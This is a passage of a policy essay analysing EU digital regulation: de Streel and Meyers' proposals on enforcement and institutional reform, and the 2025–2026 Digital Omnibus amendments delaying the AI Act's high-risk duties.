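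De Streel and Meyers recommend an "enforcement pyramid", an idea from the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite. A regulator starts at the base with guidance and persuasion, and moves up to sanctions only if a firm does not respond. Most cases should end near the bottom, which saves time and encourages firms to build their own compliance systems.

For the choice screen, the Commission might first explain what a fair design looks like. If the gatekeeper still claimed to be unsure, the Commission could specify the design in a formal decision. If the gatekeeper understood the requirement but refused to comply, the Commission could open proceedings and eventually impose a fine. *DMA@1* likewise distinguishes uncertainty, which calls for a specification, from disagreement, which calls for enforcement.

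De Streel and Meyers want competitors, business customers and users to help the regulator by reporting violations and contributing to the design of remedies. Civil society groups and independent auditors would add further scrutiny. An app developer will notice a broken interface long before an official does, but it may fear retaliation from the gatekeeper that distributes its app, so *DMA@1* suggests online forums where businesses can raise technical problems anonymously.

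The first year of the DMA illustrates a weakness in the pyramid. Persuasion works when firms believe that sanctions will follow, but a gatekeeper that profits from delay has an incentive to prolong discussions. As a partial remedy, *DMA@1* proposes that a gatekeeper that finds the Commission's stated position unclear should request a formal specification. If it does not, the Commission may assume that the guidance was clear and expect compliance.

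### Dividing the Commission's roles

Whether firms believe in the sanctions also depends on who imposes them. In a section headed "Breaking up the European Commission", de Streel and Meyers argue that the Commission's roles conflict. It is reluctant to take national governments to court for breaking EU law because it needs their support for its proposals. In 2023 it opened 529 such cases, the fewest in ten years. It also evaluates laws it proposed, and in their view it played down the GDPR's harm to innovation. Finally, it deals with geopolitics while regulating foreign companies, so other governments may try to bargain over enforcement.

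The last conflict became real in August 2025, when President Trump threatened sanctions against EU officials who enforce the DSA. *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, recounts the threat and warns that the Commission might go easy on American firms to avoid trade retaliation, or treat them too harshly under protectionist pressure at home. The DSA requires "complete independence" of the national authorities that enforce it, but Verfassungsblog (2025), a constitutional law site, notes that the law sets no similar requirement for the Commission.

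De Streel's proposals range from modest to drastic. *DMA@1* proposes moving the Commission's DMA staff, who report to two departments, into a single independent unit with its own premises and budget. De Streel and Meyers propose separate teams for drafting, enforcing and evaluating laws. Their most ambitious option is to split the Commission into a political executive, a regulatory authority and an agency that enforces single market rules against member states.

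They also propose a European Digital Agency, a fuller version of the regulator de Streel suggested in 2019. It could take over the Commission's enforcement powers under the EU's digital laws and deal with companies that operate across the EU. National regulators would monitor compliance, handle complaints and perhaps supervise smaller firms, and their heads would take part in the agency's main decisions. The model is again banking supervision, where the European Central Bank works in joint teams with national authorities. The agency could also simplify coordination, since *DMA@2* counts more than 270 EU and national bodies involved in digital oversight.

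At the launch of *Improving EU Institutional Design to Better Supervise Digital Platforms*, a 2022 report he wrote with Monti, de Streel called it "pragmatic" to leave some enforcement with the Commission, because a new authority would take time and money to build. He thought a separate authority would better guarantee independence in the long term.

The treaties are a serious obstacle. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the institutions can hand to other bodies. It relaxed the limits in 2014, but an agency's powers must still be precisely defined, and deciding whether a gatekeeper has complied "effectively" takes a lot of judgement. The banking model does not solve this, because it relies on a treaty provision that expressly allows the EU to give supervisory tasks to the European Central Bank. The treaty also gives the Commission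 the power to take member states to court, so moving that power to a new agency would probably require treaty change. De Streel and Meyers do not discuss these limits.

De Streel and Meyers treat the Commission's dependence on the European Parliament, which can dismiss it, as a threat to impartial regulation. Others could reasonably see it as democratic control. De Streel and Meyers note that banking supervision must be transparent to remain accountable, and they would involve national regulators in decisions. Those safeguards may be enough for judging a browser menu, but they are less convincing for the DSA, where the enforcer may have to weigh free expression against the harm that online content causes.

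They concede that dividing the Commission would take time and might permanently deprive the EU of some of the benefits of running related policies together. They say that the agency's powers should depend on the costs and benefits of EU enforcement, but do not estimate either. They cite research that independent regulators are more predictable and effective, but largely assume that better enforcement would lead to innovation and growth, much as the Commission did for the DMA.

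Independent evaluation is easier to defend than a new enforcer because the Court of Auditors already exists and giving it this task would take no decisions away from elected politicians. Bassini, Maggiolino and de Streel accept that assessments should not unduly delay policy or replace political choices, so the legislature could still keep a law that failed its evaluation.

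## The simplification debate and the AI Act, late 2025 to September 2026

In 2024 two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, wrote reports that echoed businesses' complaints about complex and burdensome EU rules. The Commission responded on 19 November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. One part amended the AI Act, whose main duties for high-risk systems were due to start less than nine months later.

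### What the Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains that the AI Act's harmonised standards were unfinished and that member states had been slow to name the authorities that would supervise the rules. Without the standards, the developer of a bank's credit model would have had to work out alone how to test it for bias.

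The Commission wanted to delay the duties until it decided that enough standards or guidance were available. They would start after a transition period following that decision, or on a final date if that came sooner. The European Parliament preferred fixed dates, which firms can plan for, and adopted that position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

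Fixed dates prevailed in the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. Duties for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, now start 16 months later than planned, and duties for AI in products that EU safety law covers start a year later.

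| Subject | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | When the Commission finds that standards or guidance are ready, with a final date | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Teaching staff about AI ("AI literacy") | The Commission and member states encourage it | Firms must support it but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
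| Systems in sensitive areas that the developer judges not to be high-risk | No registration | Simpler registration |
| Marking AI-generated content | Six more months for systems already on sale | Four more months |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | No new ban | Ban |

The delay will also have effects after the duties begin, because a system already on the market by then does not have to meet them until its developer significantly changes the design. For example, a developer that first sells a credit model in November 2027 can keep selling the same model to other banks without meeting the duties.

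The law also gives a larger supervisory role to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The office will oversee AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI systems inside the largest online platforms. This may make enforcement more consistent, but it shifts power towards the Commission, whereas de Streel wants an independent enforcer.

Lawmakers had split the AI amendments from the rest of the package to meet the August deadline. The proposed changes to the GDPR and other laws were still being negotiated after the AI part took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

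### Is EU law too cautious?

De Streel and Meyers published their paper on regulation and competitiveness in the same month as the Omnibus. They asked whether EU laws are merely badly designed or set standards that are too demanding. Letta had proposed dealing with these problems in turn, first by simplifying administration and then by negotiating over what the rules should achieve. The Commission had said very little about the negotiation.

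De Streel and Meyers think the caution of EU law "can be overstated", especially in recent digital laws. They cite the DSA's rules for the largest platforms and the AI Act's rules on deploying AI. In their view, these rules require firms to consider the law's aims when they design a service, but give them some freedom in how they meet those aims instead of dictating a standard.

That shows that the rules are flexible, but flexible rules can still be cautious. The developer of a credit model, for example, may choose its own methods but must meet the Act's requirements before selling the model. A better argument for their view is that most AI systems are not high-risk and face few or no duties under the Act.

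Strict standards can also help European firms, which have high wage and energy costs and compete on quality, by stopping worse products from undercutting them. But their customers then pay for quality they may not need. De Streel and Meyers also doubt the Commission's frequent claim that tough rules encourage people to use a technology by building trust. They accept that this may be true but want evidence, because the extra cost could discourage more users than the trust attracts.

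De Streel and Meyers see a bigger danger in strict rules for sectors where Europe has no companies yet. Legislators may assume that Europe has nothing to lose there, and no European firm exists to object. The rules then make it harder for one to emerge. In the AI Act negotiations, the two write, some legislators reconsidered the more burdensome proposals only because the French developer Mistral might become a European champion. Mistral had political connections that most start-ups lack. De Streel and Meyers suggest that forward-looking lawmakers might set higher standards where European firms are strong and looser ones where they have yet to appear.

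The point about absent start-ups is good, but looser rules are harder to defend as the remedy. Risk-based regulation ties a firm's duties to the harm it could cause, and a biased credit model harms the same applicants whether a French or an American company built it. Looser rules would also help American developers first, because they already have products to sell.

De Streel and Meyers are wary of openly favouring European firms. They would first address laws that treat similar services differently, which often hurts European ones. For years EU telecoms law covered text messages but not messages sent over the internet, which put mostly European operators at a disadvantage to mostly foreign apps. They also criticise lawmakers' attempt to exclude DMA gatekeepers from a scheme for sharing financial data, because this would penalise a few companies for the popularity of their other services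 and might keep useful competitors out of finance.

### When a rule can promote innovation

De Streel and Meyers want innovation to be an explicit aim of EU regulation, with indicators to show whether a law helps or hinders it. They accept that innovation is hard to measure, because a radical invention may be worth more than many small improvements and some inventions do harm. Their paper *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, published in September 2026, considers when a rule can be good for innovation.

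The economist Michael Porter argued in 1991 that tough environmental rules could spur innovation. Researchers have since found reasonable evidence that such rules steer innovation in new directions and prompt some additional innovation. They disagree more about whether the rules also make firms more productive. Very little research has tested Porter's idea on digital law, although the Commission has defended laws such as the GDPR as good for innovation.

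Meyers and de Streel argue that a rule promotes innovation only if it corrects a market failure, and that lawmakers need good evidence of the failure. Without a market failure, firms already profit from innovating, and the rule just diverts money into compliance. Market power is one such failure. For example, banks controlled their customers' financial data, and open banking rules let other firms build services with it. Another failure arises when investments depend on each other. Drivers won't buy electric cars without chargers, for instance, and companies won't build chargers without cars.

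Firms also need an alternative to switch to. A carbon price encouraged innovation because firms could turn to renewable energy and more efficient machines. Without those alternatives, it would have worked mainly as a tax.

The AI Act might pass this test if buyers cannot tell safe systems from dangerous ones and therefore avoid both. That would require evidence, which Meyers and de Streel do not try to provide. They doubt another supposed benefit, that other countries would copy the Act and so spare European firms a disadvantage, and few countries have copied it.

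The Act could fail the test and still be justified, because Meyers and de Streel accept that laws protecting consumers or fundamental rights need not promote innovation. In 2016, de Streel and Larouche had made a market failure a condition for any new rule on a digital service. The 2026 test is narrower and easier to defend, but it is less useful for judging a law like the AI Act.

### How strict is too strict?

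Studies of environmental rules often find that innovation first rises and then falls as the rules get stricter, forming an upside-down U. Suppose a factory earns €90,000 a year before carbon costs and emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A cleaner furnace would cost €30,000 a year and cut emissions by 800 tonnes.

| Carbon price per tonne | Yearly cost with the old furnace | Yearly cost with the cleaner furnace | Owner's best choice |
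|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €10,000 | €32,000 | Pay and change nothing |
| €50 | €50,000 | €40,000 | Buy the cleaner furnace |
| €500 | €500,000 | €130,000 | Close the factory |

The rule costs money and achieves nothing if the price is €10, and it destroys the business if the price is €500. A government that starts too low can see that emissions have not changed and raise the price.

Digital law has no common unit, like the tonne, for measuring its aims. A credit model should predict repayment well, treat groups fairly and respect privacy, and these aims can conflict. To find out whether the model disadvantages an ethnic minority, the developer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The July 2026 law widens an exception to this restriction, so more firms may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary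 and other data will not do, and they must delete the data afterwards. That settles one conflict, but the right level of strictness still can't be calculated, because privacy lost and discrimination avoided can't be measured on the same scale.

Meyers and de Streel recognise the difficulty and ask lawmakers to at least attempt the calibration and adjust as they learn. Lawmakers can also choose milder tools, such as disclosure duties or liability for harm, before banning anything. The curve gives a reason to doubt that every cut in the AI Act's duties will help innovation, but it cannot show whether the Act is too strict, since nobody knows where the curve's peak lies.

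### Late standards and longer deadlines

Firms need time to redesign products and build up expertise, and Meyers and de Streel warn that a short deadline can pull people away from research. But a long deadline, they add, gives firms time to lobby for an extension. They cite the EU's ban on new combustion-engine cars, and write that in the run-up to it carmakers seemed more preoccupied with cheating emissions tests than with meeting the challenge. The example is weak, because Volkswagen's cheating came to light in 2015 and the EU adopted the ban only in 2023.

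Meyers and de Streel's worry about the AI Act is better founded. The EU postponed duties because the harmonised standards, which industry experts help to write, were late. Companies may conclude that they can delay the next law by working slowly on its standards. Meyers and de Streel call this "slow-walking" and present it as a future risk, with no evidence that anyone did it this time.

Daniel Schnurr (2025), a professor at Regensburg and a CERRE research fellow, offers a more innocent explanation in *The digital omnibus*. He observes that industry and civil society had focused on general-purpose models and paid less attention to high-risk uses in particular sectors. He considers the extension reasonable because firms had little guidance on how to apply the rules. Meyers and de Streel also consider the longer transition one of the Omnibus's improvements. The delay may be sensible and still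 set a bad precedent, so the two views are compatible.

Parliament's fixed dates reduce the incentive to stall. Under the Commission's plan, late standards would have delayed the duties, though only until a final date. Now the duties for credit models start in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. But lawmakers have already moved one fixed date, 2 August 2026. The new deadline would be more credible if the Commission prepared common specifications, its own substitute for missing standards, well before the end of 2027.

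### Rewarding firms that sign the code

Guidance will matter even more after the Omnibus, because the Commission announced about a dozen sets of guidelines alongside it. Meyers and de Streel want guidelines to be safe harbours that firms can depart from without suspicion. They also suggest comfort letters, which the Commission's competition department already issues. These letters resemble the business review letters de Streel recommended in 2019.

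Their treatment of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models is inconsistent. They warn that closer scrutiny of developers who do not sign brings back detailed rules, yet later in the same paper they describe lighter supervision of signatories as a useful reward for engaging with the regulator. In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust", while other developers should expect more requests for information and for access to their models.

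Meyers and de Streel do not discuss the tension, but the Commission's reasoning suggests a way to reduce it. The Commission says it will ask non-signatories more questions because it will know less about how they comply. If so, a developer that refuses to sign but explains its own safety methods just as fully should face no more questions than a signatory. Lighter supervision would then be a reward for openness. If the Commission still asks such a developer more questions, the developer is worse off for not signing, and the code works as a detailed rule.

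The July 2026 law ended the Commission's power to give the code general validity across the EU, which was the formal way to make it binding. It also describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". Developers may rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate, but, unlike a harmonised standard, it gives them no presumption of compliance. Signatories therefore get less certainty than under a full safe harbour, while developers who do not sign still face extra scrutiny.

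Meyers and de Streel also want penalties for firms that withhold information or never propose a genuine solution. A regulator might respond by returning to detailed, restrictive rules, which large platforms may fear more than fines. This threat could work on a single dominant platform, but it suits the AI Act less well. The Act's requirements bind every developer of a high-risk system, so new detailed rules would also punish those that cooperate.

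### An amendment without an impact assessment

De Streel has for years asked the EU to study a law's likely effects before adopting it. The Commission made no impact assessment for the AI part of the Omnibus because it considered the amendments technical and saw no policy options it could "meaningfully" compare. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later adopted alternatives to the Commission's proposal. They chose fixed dates over a moving one and kept versions of the literacy and registration duties that the Commission had wanted to drop.

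The Commission consulted widely and published a working document with estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. The estimate covers administrative costs but not what people may lose while the protections are delayed. The Commission also said it did not expect the proposal to alter the Act's impact on fundamental rights, which is hard to reconcile with postponing the duties that protect those rights.

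The estimate also excludes the benefit that Meyers and de Streel care about most, the products firms might develop if the rules did not stand in the way. They complain that programmes to cut burdens usually overlook these products and count the costs of what businesses already do. Yet they do not mention the missing impact assessment in their September paper, which is surprising given how much weight de Streel puts on evidence.

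*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament, came closer to making that criticism. It recommends that Parliament require clearer evidence for each major amendment, including who would save money and how much. De Streel sat on the study's advisory board but did not write it.

Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė also collected objections to the Omnibus. Those about rights mostly concern the GDPR. Under the proposal, data would count as personal for a company only if that company could identify the person. Critics fear that the same record could therefore be protected at one company but not at another. On the AI part, they object that wider use of sensitive data leaves more to developers' judgement, which supervisors must be able to check, and that weaker AI literacy duties could lead firms to neglect training.

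Other objections concern discretion. Firms could have planned for the moving start date only by predicting when the Commission would declare the standards ready. Several amendments in the package also contain clauses whose meaning depends on context. Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė think such clauses may stop some firms from doing more than the law requires, but may also cause disputes. That objection applies to principles-based rules in general, and so to much of what de Streel recommends.

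In its *Response to EU Digital Fitness Check Consultation* (2026), the technology trade association CCIA Europe calls the Omnibus proposals "limited tweaks" and asks for a fundamental restructuring of EU digital law. It argues that overlapping digital rules contribute to barriers within the EU that the International Monetary Fund compares to a 110% tariff on services. De Streel and Meyers also cite this figure to show that the single market is incomplete, but they blame this largely on differences between member states. Fewer EU rules would not remove those differences, and might add to them if national laws filled the gap.

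Meyers and de Streel agree that the Omnibus somewhat reduces complexity and cost, but does not make the rules more flexible, aim them at genuine market failures or ensure that regulators have the capacity they need. They still reject deregulation as a general solution, because some rules, such as those on open banking, create the competition that drives innovation.

They had hoped for more from the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of how EU digital laws work together. In CERRE's *A More Coherent EU Digital Rulebook* (2026), they argue that lawmakers often pass laws with competing aims and leave regulators to reconcile them. The DMA, for example, requires gatekeepers to open their devices to other app stores, while cybersecurity law requires the devices to be secure. The DMA has a security exemption but does not specify whether a small risk outweighs a large gain in competition.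 The DSA alone interacts with 54 other EU laws.

Resolving such conflicts means openly putting one aim above another, and politicians have little to gain from that. By September 2026 Meyers and de Streel feared that the controversy over the Omnibus had left the Commission too weak politically for a meaningful rewrite.
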